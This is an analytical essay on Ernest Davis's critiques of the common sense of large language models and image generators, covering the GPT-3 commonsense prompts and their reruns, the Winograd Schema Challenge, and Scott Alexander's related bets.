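# Ernest Davis's criticism of large language models: his critics and his track record

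## What Davis says language models lack, and how the claim can be tested

Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who studies common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, time, space, people and causes that nearly every adult has but rarely states. Since 2020 he has argued, often with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that large language models (LLMs) lack this knowledge and that people should not trust them. An LLM, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4, is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Critics reply that later models solve most of the problems that Davis showed earlier models getting wrong.

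Davis joined the university in 1983 and received his doctorate from Yale a year later. For most of his career he has tried to write common sense down in a form that a computer could use. His textbook *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* came out in 1990. He later published a journal article on how a box works and another, 39 pages long with an 18-page appendix, on pouring liquids. According to Davis and Marcus in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus sought Davis out because of the textbook when he returned to AI after a long break. Their survey of commonsense reasoning made the cover of *Communications of the ACM* in 2015, and in 2019 they published *Rebooting AI*, a book in which they called for machines with common sense and explicit models of the world.

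Davis also tests AI systems himself, usually by writing problems by hand and reading the answers. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists such tests, from Google Translate in 2016 to image generators and ChatGPT's mathematics in July 2025.

### From odd errors to a missing world model

An LLM produces text one fragment at a time, each a word or part of a word. It starts with the user's prompt, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at 0 the model always picks the most likely fragment. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the fragments that came next in the training text get high probabilities. Nothing in this procedure requires the network to represent a glass or a kitchen, but it might come to do so because that would help it predict.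 The two sides disagree about this possibility.

Davis and Marcus base their argument on the mistakes that models make. In one of their prompts for GPT-3, a thirsty person with a bad cold has absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that GPT-3 wrote this because similar phrases often follow phrases about being unable to smell something and drinking it, whereas a person would have asked whether grape juice is dangerous. They concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more."

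Marcus and Davis argued that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would happen next. Their 2021 article, *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, put it first among seven things that a general intelligence needs. A household robot has to keep track of what is in the house, and a reader of a story has to keep track of where everyone is and what has happened to them. Knowledge also has to be reusable. For example, somebody who knows that most people in Warsaw speak Polish can use that fact to guess what language Lech speaks, or to decide to learn a little Polish before a visit. They wrote that LLMs can do almost anything once, for a demonstration, but can do very little reliably.

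The error is better established than the conclusion that GPT-3 lacks a world model. GPT-3 got the juice question right when Davis and Marcus reworded it as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. They answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That seems an obviously sound reason for distrust, but it is weaker evidence about what is inside the network, since a patchy world model, or one that GPT-3 often fails to use, would produce the same mix of correct answers and absurd mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes about physics (Davis co-wrote a 2020 study of one), and nobody infers that they have no understanding of the physical world.

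Davis and Marcus have since softened the wording. In their essay on 70 years of common sense, from around the turn of 2025, they grant that newer models no longer make GPT-3's specific mistakes, and that one could argue that LLMs have "knowledge of some form." But they say the models still lack dependable reasoning about things and their properties. Davis's example was an OpenAI model that answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth.

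### Who answers for what

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander summarized the critics' case as a cycle. A company releases a new AI, and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus," shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same sort then succeeds at them, and the objectors find slightly less trivial tasks. Alexander's description did not mention Davis, but Marcus replied within a day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that much of what Alexander had ascribed to him was joint work, and that he and Davis "share whatever credit or blame there is to go around."

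That seems a fair rule for work they did together. Davis is responsible for the texts he signed and the tests he helped design, but not for forecasts that Marcus published alone. His own list makes it fairly easy to tell who worked on which tests. He tested GPT-3 with Marcus, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 with Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and GPT-4's mathematics with Aaronson. He is the only person named on the later tests of pictures with odd body parts.

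Deep-learning researchers did answer one text that Davis co-signed, the 2021 essay attacking a long Stanford report on "foundation models," the report's name for large networks that others then adapt to many tasks. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) responded to the report's critics as a group and named Davis only to thank him for his commentary. They did not discuss the juice example. They agreed that existing models were shaky foundations and denied having called them the foundation of all AI. But they argued that such models can train on images and video as well as text, which ties words to things, and can work alongside the explicit reasoning methods that Davis favours.

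### Four claims that need different evidence

Much of the quarrel consists of answering one claim with evidence about another. At least four are in circulation.

A claim that a particular model fails a particular prompt can be refuted by giving the same model the same prompt and getting good answers. Several runs are better than one, because at a high temperature a single bad answer shows only that bad answers are possible. The success of a newer model such as GPT-4 has no bearing on whether Davis and Marcus were right about GPT-3 in 2020.

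One claim is that models of this kind fail a class of problem, such as keeping track of where objects are. Giving an old test unchanged to a newer model provides some evidence about this claim, but less once the test is public, because the questions or their answers may have entered the training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a related worry, that companies keep updating their models on novel test items, so that the models look more sophisticated while the underlying computation stays the same. New problems are better evidence, especially if somebody fixes the list before seeing any answers and also gives it to ordinary people. The list should include problems that the old model got right. According to Marcus, Davis objected that Alexander "couldn't detect backsliding" because he had retested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed.

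Testing a claim about a class of problems also requires a pass mark. Davis and Marcus ask for reliability, but neither the 2020 nor the 2021 essay specifies how often a model must be right. Without that figure, an examiner can keep asking questions until the model makes a mistake.

*The cause is a missing world model.* This diagnosis predicts failure on new problems, so broad success on them would count against it. Researchers can test it more directly by looking inside the network for a state that tracks, say, where some clothes are during a story, then changing that state and checking whether the model's answer about their location changes to match. If it does, the model has a world model of at least that story. Test scores alone may never satisfy Marcus. In 2022 he attributed the improvements to more data about word sequences and treated the remaining failures as signs of the missing model.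 On that reading, no result can count against the diagnosis unless its defenders say beforehand which problems models will keep failing. He also exempted LLMs joined to symbolic systems (programs that work by explicit rules), so a chatbot that succeeds by writing and running code does not clearly refute him.

Anyone can test a forecast that AI will not do X by date Y by waiting until that date, provided that X is clear enough for both sides to agree on whether it happened. The result is little help in explaining why AI succeeded or failed. Engineers might prove the forecast wrong by adding a calculator or a database to a model that has no world model, or a model with a good world model might miss the date because it lacks a robot body.

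### The Winograd Schema Challenge

By then, AI systems had beaten a test of common sense that Davis had helped to write. The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Levesque wrote the first eighteen puzzles. Davis wrote 89 more that year, most of them in one summer month of working an hour a day, and later helped to run its only competition.

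Levesque's best-known puzzle concerns a trophy that will not fit into a brown suitcase "because it is too large." The machine has to identify what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. People can tell because they know that a thing will not fit into a container if the thing is too big or the container too small. Having two versions guards against simple tricks. Because the examiners pick a version at random, a program that always chose the nearer noun would score 50%. The rules also exclude pairs that can be solved from word meanings alone (pills cannot be pregnant) or from common associations (racecars go with "fast").

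*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to solve most of the challenge's puzzles. At the 2016 competition, the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems, little better than chance. On the standard collection of 273 sentences, the first program to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018. Another reached 63.7% the same year, and scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The last score came from RoBERTa, a language model given extra training on a large set of similar sentences. People score about 92% on puzzles from the same collection.

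Davis and his co-authors, including Marcus and Levesque's early collaborator Leora Morgenstern, nevertheless denied that machines had acquired common sense. One of their reasons was that word association was enough to solve some of the test's puzzles. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can choose the roof without understanding the sentence. Other researchers had found 37 such sentences among the 273. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a further experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences. It still picked the official answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

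Leaks cannot fully explain the scores, though. A program that got all 37 easy sentences right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without any special training on such puzzles, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's criticism concerned systems that had been specially trained on them.

Their better argument is that a system that can use the fact about things and containers to interpret a pronoun may not be able to use it for anything else. People use the same fact to read a sentence, follow a video, pack a case or program a robot. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice.

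They also said they had been wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to as well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, predicting "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would beat the challenge without any understanding.

This admission complicates the case against LLMs. If a machine can succeed at a task without the knowledge a person would use, its failures may not reveal the same gaps in knowledge that they would in a person. A person who thought a teaspoon of grape juice was deadly would be badly confused about juice. GPT-3 may have given that answer because of a similar confusion, or because it was continuing the prompt as the opening of a murder story.

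### Is a test disowned once a machine passes it?

An unsympathetic reader will object that Davis helped create the Winograd Schema Challenge, then called it the wrong test after machines passed it. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) also treats the challenge as defeated through weaknesses that a program can exploit without human-level intelligence, but this agreement does not answer the objection that Davis changed his mind after the fact.

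His writings from before the defeat partly clear him of moving the goalposts. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Davis (2014) objected to school science exams as tests of AI while machines were still a long way from passing them. He argued that exams leave out whatever "any fool knows," because there is no point in asking a question that every pupil gets right. A program could therefore handle the equations of general relativity without knowing that a watermelon will not fit into a sandwich bag, even folded. He added that an AI program has no mental age, since its strengths and weaknesses do not match those of any human being. An appendix gave examples of the problems he wanted instead, including one that asks how long a dead cow will take to come back to life. In 2022 he was still using much the same question, this time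 to test GPT-3, which worked out step by step that the answer was nine months.

Davis did change his standard on the Winograd challenge. In the same paper, he expected some program to pass it eventually, "if natural language abilities and the inference mechanisms they require advance sufficiently." At that time, he still treated a pass as a sign of real progress in inference.

Another claim in the 2014 paper has held up less well. Davis wrote that nobody could solve the science-exam problems with statistics over surface features, and that solving them would almost certainly take major advances in knowledge representation and reasoning. LLMs now pass much harder science exams after learning mainly from text. Either surface statistics can do more than he thought, or LLMs do more than correlate words, which is all that he and Marcus credited them with in 2020. Contamination may explain some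 of these results, and Davis had already noticed in 2014 that one of the exams reused very similar questions from year to year, but it is hard to believe that contamination explains them all.

By the time of the Winograd paper, Davis had collected 157 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for common sense, and his *Surveys and commentary* lists a 41-page survey of such benchmarks from 2023. Almost none of the 157 let the machine answer in its own words. He and his co-authors doubted that any large set of small, uniform questions could adequately test common sense. They suggested instead having a system read a long document and answer open questions about it, carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, or face an examiner who keeps probing.

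LLMs now do the first two every day for ordinary users, so the remaining dispute over those suggestions is how often LLMs get them wrong. Probing is roughly what Davis does in his informal experiments. It can find failures that no multiple-choice test would, but it also lets the examiner choose the questions, judge the answers and decide when to stop.

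## The GPT-3 commonsense prompts and their reruns on later models

The grape-juice answer came from a larger test. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis collected 157 answers from GPT-3 to about 80 prompts, most of them little stories for it to continue. OpenAI had kept putting off their requests for access, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. He ran nearly all of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7.

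Marcus and Davis (2020) published and graded every answer in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, which were nearly right or barely possible. The magazine article printed six of the failures as its main examples. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed to "remove the door" by sawing it in half with a table saw. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 ended the story with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

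The 45% success rate is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled sensibly, but kept no record of those. The test does show that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes about many everyday subjects. Marcus and Davis candidly called their totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to measure progress with the prompts, but both sides later used them for that purpose.

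### Prompt wording and temperature

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *GPT 3* that a right answer can prove a model knows something, but a wrong answer can't prove it doesn't, because the prompt or the settings may be at fault. Similarly, a child can easily fail an IQ test on purpose but is unlikely to ace one by accident. On this view, the test is "whether any prompt works." Gwern also thought AI Dungeon was a poor way to test GPT-3, because the game's makers had trained its model further on adventure stories and its first reply to a custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. When Summers-Stay gave the prompts that had failed in the game directly to GPT-3, it got about half of them right.

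Davis's own experiments show how much the wording matters. In one test from *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis 2022), the prompt said that a cow named Bess had died and asked when she would be alive again. GPT-3 suggested that she might be, in a sense, once a museum displayed her bones. When Davis asked whether Bess would ever be alive again, GPT-3 said she never would. So it could produce the relevant fact, but not when the question assumed the opposite. This supports Gwern's view that GPT-3 had the knowledge, but also Davis's view that it was unreliable, since users often ask badly worded questions.

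The likely continuation of a prompt can also differ from the answer the examiner wants. Marcus marked GPT-2 wrong for continuing "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish." Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet* (2022) that Americans who grew up in New Jersey don't tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a good guess at what such a person would write. When he changed the prompt to ask about the first language of someone from Trenton, a newer GPT-3 answered English.

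Gwern's rule needs a limit, though. Someone who tries enough prompts will eventually get a right answer by luck or steer the model towards it unintentionally. The rewording that got GPT-3 to answer the grape-juice question correctly offered it two options, "dangerous" and "safe," so a random guess would have been right half the time. A successful rewording is much better evidence if the answer is hard to guess and the same wording also works on new questions.

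Setting the temperature too high or too low can mislead someone testing a model. A high setting makes the model pick unlikely words more often, so Gwern advises a low one for questions with a right answer. But a commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* pointed out that if the most likely next word leads to a wrong answer, a model at temperature 0 will give that answer every time. This happens even if the model would nearly always find the right answer by generating several at random and keeping the one it rates most probable.

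Temperature made a large difference in Marcus and Davis's test. Of the first 21 prompts on their list that Summers-Stay ran at both settings, mostly about physical objects, GPT-3 passed 14 at temperature 0 and only 2 at 0.7. Some answers at 0 passed partly because they were bland. "You can't eat it", for example, was good enough for the prompt about soup with a fork. But the network and its knowledge were the same at both settings, and an examiner who had used only 0 would have formed a very different opinion of it from one who had used only 0.7.

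### Alexander retries six prompts

In June 2022, Alexander gave the six prompts from the magazine article to an improved GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He counted four clear successes. In two of them, the dry cleaning was now at the dry cleaner's, and the table fit through the doorway once its legs were taken off. He gave half a point for a story about a lawyer who has stained his suit and decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The new output said that this would not normally be appropriate but that the court might be lenient. He marked the sixth answer, about buying a boy named Jack a top, wrong because it had Penny say that Jack would "like a bottom."

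Alexander also retried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, from an essay that Marcus wrote without Davis. The newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one grades. Alexander wrote that Marcus might be right that these models lacked some essential part of intelligence, but that the examples did not show it, because the next model or two kept getting them right.

Davis was right to object that Alexander had retried only failures. If GPT-3 had a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly in both 2020 and 2022, a retest of six old failures would produce four or more successes 34% of the time (22 of 64 possible outcomes), even though the model had not improved.

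The coin-toss assumption is unrealistic, since some prompts were much harder for GPT-3 than others. It failed the grape-juice prompt in all four of its 2020 runs, two of which had a word missing. The assumption is more realistic for two of Alexander's four successes, the table and lemonade prompts, because the 2020 model had already passed them at the other temperature. Its answer to the table prompt was to take the table apart. The magazine had printed the failures, so Alexander counted two abilities as new in his retest even though GPT-3 had shown them before.

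### The rerun of the whole list

Rerunning every prompt avoids this bias, and Davis and Marcus did so within days. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they gave 80 prompts to the text-davinci-002 version and graded 40 answers as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement. They granted that the new model was much less prone to bizarre answers and strange tangents, but they also found that it did worse on some prompts. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but the new version answered five.

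With only 80 prompts, five percentage points could easily be luck. A bigger problem is that the two tests used different settings. The 2020 figure mixes answers at temperature 0 with answers at 0.7, while the 2022 test used only 0.7. Davis and Marcus's own grades on the 21 prompts mentioned above, about a quarter of the list, show what a difference this makes:

| Model and temperature | Success | Flawed | Failure |
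|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, at 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-3 in 2020, at 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-3 in 2022, at 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

Compared with the old answers at the same temperature, the newer model gained six successes and lost none, though a couple of less important settings still differed. Compared with the old answers at temperature 0, it gained two and lost eight. Whether GPT-3 had improved or got worse on these prompts therefore depends on which 2020 run is used, and the headline figure of 50% against 45% combines the two comparisons. The frog example is weak evidence for the same reason, since one wrong answer at temperature 0.7 does not show that the newer model had lost the ability to add and subtract.

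Davis and Marcus graded strictly, as they acknowledged. When a restaurant served soup without a spoon, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw, and they failed the answer because of the fork. For the grape juice, it now wrote that the drink was "not going to taste great" but would probably be fine, and they marked that flawed. In a longer story, a woman named Tessa adopts a dog from her friend Grace because someone named Katie is allergic to it. The story makes sense until the last line, where the dog and Katie become best friends. That is a real mistake about who lives where, but it also shows that a model that writes more has more chances to fail.

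They were stricter than before on at least one point. In 2020, they did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating parts of the prompt after a reasonable answer, because repetition "does not demonstrate a failure of understanding." In 2022, GPT-3 gave a quite fitting continuation of a Thomas Mann passage about a dog chasing a hare and then repeated some earlier lines, and they marked the answer flawed.

Strict grading does not account for the failures, however. Giving half a point for every flawed answer would raise both years' scores by about five points and leave the gap between them unchanged. Even a lenient grader would have to mark as wrong the answer that somebody who has 15 trophies, sells five and adds one is left with 16. Davis and Marcus were right that GPT-3 still made many elementary mistakes in 2022, but their evidence that it had hardly improved is much weaker.

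### GPT-4 and the contamination objection

In March 2023, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong gave GPT-4 the fifteen prompts from Alexander's essay, six by Davis and Marcus and nine by Marcus alone. GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly. The only help was an instruction to complete each prompt in 50 words or less.

Readers objected at once that the prompts were famous by then and had almost certainly entered GPT-4's training data. One reply, only partly true, was that the web pages mostly contained GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that copied text would have learned to repeat those. Some good answers were online too. Marcus and Davis had explained in their article how to get a table through a doorway, and Alexander had printed several good answers with a tick beside each. A better reply came from someone who had reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander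 had also paired the nine older prompts with similar ones of his own in 2022 and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

A couple of rewordings is very little evidence. Still, anyone who attributes GPT-4's success to contamination would also have to explain why it succeeded on the altered versions, and a model that can apply an answer from a published example to a new one has learned something more useful than the example itself.

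Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full list on a model from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would be easy, but it would prove little because the original prompts have been public for so many years. A better test would use new prompts of the same kinds, run each one several times, and have the answers graded by someone who does not know which model wrote them.

### What more failures would mean

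By mid-2022 both sides agreed that the models were improving. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but he saw "zero qualitative change." The article had sorted its examples into kinds of reasoning, such as biological, physical and social, and he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a language model had solved any of them.

Alexander answered in a second essay that this was a strange conclusion to draw from a rising trend. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and GPT-3 roughly a hundred billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the irresponsible answer because nobody knows how to make the comparison. If a network a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons poorly, and one a hundred thousand times smaller reasons worse, he saw no reason to expect the improvement to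 stop short of the human level. Marcus could not name a kind of problem that such models would never solve. Alexander did not claim to know that they would solve them all, and he put the odds that scaling could produce world models close to 50-50.

Alexander also doubted that people have world models in the clean sense that Marcus had in mind. He gave the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. If these were the same fifteen prompts, the gap was one and a half prompts, and one child is a small sample. But his argument does not depend on the exact score. Five-year-olds make silly mistakes, and nobody concludes that they are missing a part that adults have. Alexander suspected that simple pattern-matching gradually deepens into something like a model of the world, in children and perhaps in networks too. The comparison's weakness is that similar scores can have different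 causes. Davis's collaborators had already learned from the Winograd Schema Challenge that a machine may pass a test using a method no person would use.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. The bet applied only if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data. Alexander turned it down because he expected them to succeed.

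The bet could not have shown whether Marcus or Alexander was right, because both men would have expected the same result. If Davis and Marcus had spent their day with GPT-4 and found thirty absurd answers, Marcus would have taken them as signs of a missing world model, and Alexander as what to expect from a model that was better than GPT-3 but still not good enough. Marcus had even allowed that there might be fewer absurd answers per attempt. A useful bet would have had to be about the failure rate, for example whether GPT-4 would beat a class of ten-year-olds on a hundred new problems that both men had approved in advance.

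One of Alexander's forecasts comes close to that. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested that one standard could be beating a ten-year-old. He gave a 97% chance that there would be a model Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. That forecast probably came true within a year, when Marcus called GPT-4 "amazing" as well as a failure in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*. Three other forecasts concern the first AI that most people will agree is generally intelligent. Alexander gave a 90% chance that it would descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, 66% that it would also do without the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus favours, and 40% that it would need no further change of paradigm.

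One reader of the GPT-4 rerun made the good point to Marcus that if some class of problem really stays hard, somebody should be able to build a test of it that models fail year after year. Marcus's later examples partly meet this challenge. In 2025, he reported that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess, which he had earlier cited as a sign that models lack world models. This is better evidence than odd remarks about lemonade, because a player who loses track of the board will eventually make an illegal move. But following the rules of chess is also harder than saying where the dry cleaning is, so the example fits Alexander's account of critics moving on to less trivial tasks as well as it fits Marcus's.

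### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

In the 2020 article, Marcus and Davis also made a more practical criticism, writing that GPT-3's understanding was so often wrong that "you can never really trust what it says." Getting the old prompts right does not answer this criticism, because a model can do that and still make up a date or a court case.

Marcus repeated the charge in March 2023, when he wrote that GPT-4 had solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. He added that nobody could yet rely on it to guide robots or scientific discovery.

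One way to test the charge is to take the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and count how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly and guessed on half of the rest would have a rate of 50% on this measure but an overall error rate of only 10%, and its users could not easily tell which answers were wrong.

Such a count is evidence about reliability and has little bearing on world models. A database that returns nothing when it has no entry would score 0% without understanding anything, and a person with excellent common sense may bluff when they don't know an answer. Davis's own experiment with GPT-3 supports this. He used a prompt that allowed GPT-3 to answer "I don't know," and it did so for many questions, including quite easy ones. When he reran some of the questions with a prompt that did not suggest this reply,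 GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know." The change in prompt affected how many answers were wrong, but the network's knowledge of the world was the same.

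## Image generators and objects with unusual parts

Davis and Marcus also applied their argument to image generators. A text-to-image system such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 trains on captioned images and generates a new image to fit a prompt. A request for an astronaut riding a horse reveals little about how the system uses the words, because anyone given only "astronaut," "horse" and "riding" would guess the same scene. A request for a horse riding an astronaut is a harder test, because it uses the same words and only the grammar shows which one is the rider. A system that relies on what is typical will wrongly draw the astronaut on the horse.

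In May 2022, Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut* showed four failed attempts by Google's Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Several researchers defended Imagen, and one suggested that it had enough common sense to reject the scene. But Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found a different wording that worked. Marcus concluded that Imagen had been able to draw the scene all along but had not understood the original sentence. He quoted an email in which Davis wrote that getting what you want by playing around with prompts "won't cut the mustard for reliable AI." Under Gwern's rule, the picture Neyshabur got would prove that Imagen had the ability.

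Marcus went too far in calling a lack of understanding the only possible explanation. Imagen may have made some use of word order, but too little to outweigh all the pictures of people on horses in its training data. Other systems could use word order more or less than Imagen did.

### Fourteen captions for DALL-E 2

A month earlier, in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) had tested the model with 14 captions aimed at what they guessed were its weaknesses, generating ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one correct image, but none produced ten correct images.

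DALL-E 2 had the most trouble with relations between objects. All ten images were wrong for a caption describing a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car that is above a toaster. The results on common sense were mixed. DALL-E 2 correctly drew a maple tree in January without leaves, but when the caption was "An old man is talking to his parents," no image showed two people older than him. When the caption described an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain with no umbrellas, half of the images included an umbrella.

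In their comments on the images, Marcus and colleagues point to a clearly correct picture for only three captions, so they seem to have graded the other two generously. They called the visual quality "stunning" but questioned whether the system was progress towards common sense or reliability. The paper records no disagreement among the three of them.

They also pointed out that the right measure of success depends on the use. A graphic artist who picks one image out of ten cares about the best one, while a safety-critical system has to be right nearly every time. The later dispute over images was largely about this difference.

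### The same 17 prompts in 2022, 2024 and 2025

That autumn, Marcus and Davis separately began testing image generators on the parts of objects. Marcus, in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, explained that nobody can say what a picture of an impossible scene should look like, so people argue endlessly over whether a system got it right. He therefore asked for pictures that are easier to judge, such as a bicycle with labels on the parts that roll on the ground. Davis (2022), in *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, tried ten odd objects, including a rabbit with four ears and a violin with strings but no bridge (the piece of wood that holds the strings up). DALL-E 2 succeeded with only one, a table with a glass top and wooden legs, which it drew correctly in two of four images.

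In November 2024, Davis gave these ten prompts and seven of Marcus's to ChatGPT-4o, which then used DALL-E 3 to draw. When a picture was wrong, he explained the problem and asked again, up to three tries in all. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) prints the full exchanges. When Davis pointed out that a rabbit had only two ears, ChatGPT's reply described a rabbit with four, but the new picture again showed two, only longer. DALL-E 3 drew nearly the same violin three times, always with a bridge, although ChatGPT's text correctly stated that without one the strings would lie flat against the body.

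In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, an essay about these results, Marcus and Davis (2024) called the improvement since 2022 slight. They suggested that a reliable link between language and the visual world "may require altogether new approaches to learning language."

Seven months later, in another report with the same title, Davis (2025) found that ChatGPT failed only four of the eleven prompts it had failed in 2024, plus one new prompt. It drew the four-eared rabbit and the bridgeless violin correctly on the first try. Davis called ChatGPT "very substantially improved" and said that most of its wrong pictures were also much closer to correct.

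Both reports refer to ChatGPT-4o, but in March 2025 OpenAI had replaced DALL-E 3 with image generation built into GPT-4o, so comparing the reports means comparing two different image generators. One could argue that this was the kind of new approach Marcus and Davis had asked for, but it tied image generation more closely to a language model, which critics of language models would be unlikely to recommend.

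The count of eleven failures is a little uncertain. Davis marked five prompts as correct in his notes from November 2024, he and Marcus counted four in their essay, and eleven failures would leave six. Some pictures were borderline. For example, the gold airplane with purple wings was correct only if the rear stabilizers count as wings.

The four old prompts that still failed in July 2025 were:

- An airplane with eagle's wings. ChatGPT kept the ordinary wings and added the eagle's.
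- A coffee cup with many holes. The cup was full, and the coffee should have been streaming out.
- A white bike with the parts you push with your feet in orange. One of the pedals was not visible.
- A bicycle with no wheels. After two corrections the chain was still wrong, and Davis remarked that the AI apparently "has no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic."

The new prompt was for an image of a bicycle, from any angle, with both pedals visible. One attempt showed both pedals, but in positions that would make the bike impossible to pedal, and the next showed only one.

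Only the airplane image clearly fails to follow the wording of its prompt. Davis's corrections for the other three were mostly about whether the object could work or whether a part was missing from view. He never complained about the colour of the pedals, and the coffee-cup prompt included no request for coffee. These are fair tests of knowledge about cups and bicycles, which Davis cares about most, but they aren't evidence that ChatGPT ignored grammar. Many adults make similar mistakes when they draw a bicycle from memory.

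Seventeen prompts are enough to show that ChatGPT had improved on them, since seven went from wrong to right and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would be improvements about once in 128 times. Like the GPT-3 prompts, these don't show how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use. The same person wrote the feedback and judged the pictures, knowing which version had drawn them. By 2025 the prompts had been online for almost three years, so their presence in the training data may have helped, though a company that had trained on the list would presumably have fixed the airplane too.

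### Alexander's bet with Vitor

Davis had no part in the best-known wager on this subject. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet $100 against Vitor, a commenter on his blog who thought that drawing such scenes correctly needed "an actual internal world model" and was about as hard as AI itself. The bet used five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth
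- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available system got three of the five right in at least one image out of ten.

Alexander announced victory after three months in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He credited Imagen with the cat, the llama and the basketball, using robots in place of people because Imagen would not generate images of humans. Readers protested, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but only five accepted the llama, whose bell looked more like a globe, and none thought the robot was a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet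 open.

| Images from | System | Prompts right | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, corrected to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, although the terms allowed ten. Gwern, the agreed judge, accepted the result, including a basketball he counted as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed terms and announced results without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologized.

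The result counts against Vitor's view that image generators could not make such pictures without a fundamental advance, unless GPT-4o has something like a world model. It has less bearing on Davis's criticism, because he was asking for reliability, and one good image out of ten is the graphic artist's standard from the DALL-E 2 paper. GPT-4o's success on the first try is more relevant to his criticism than the win, though five first tries are very few.

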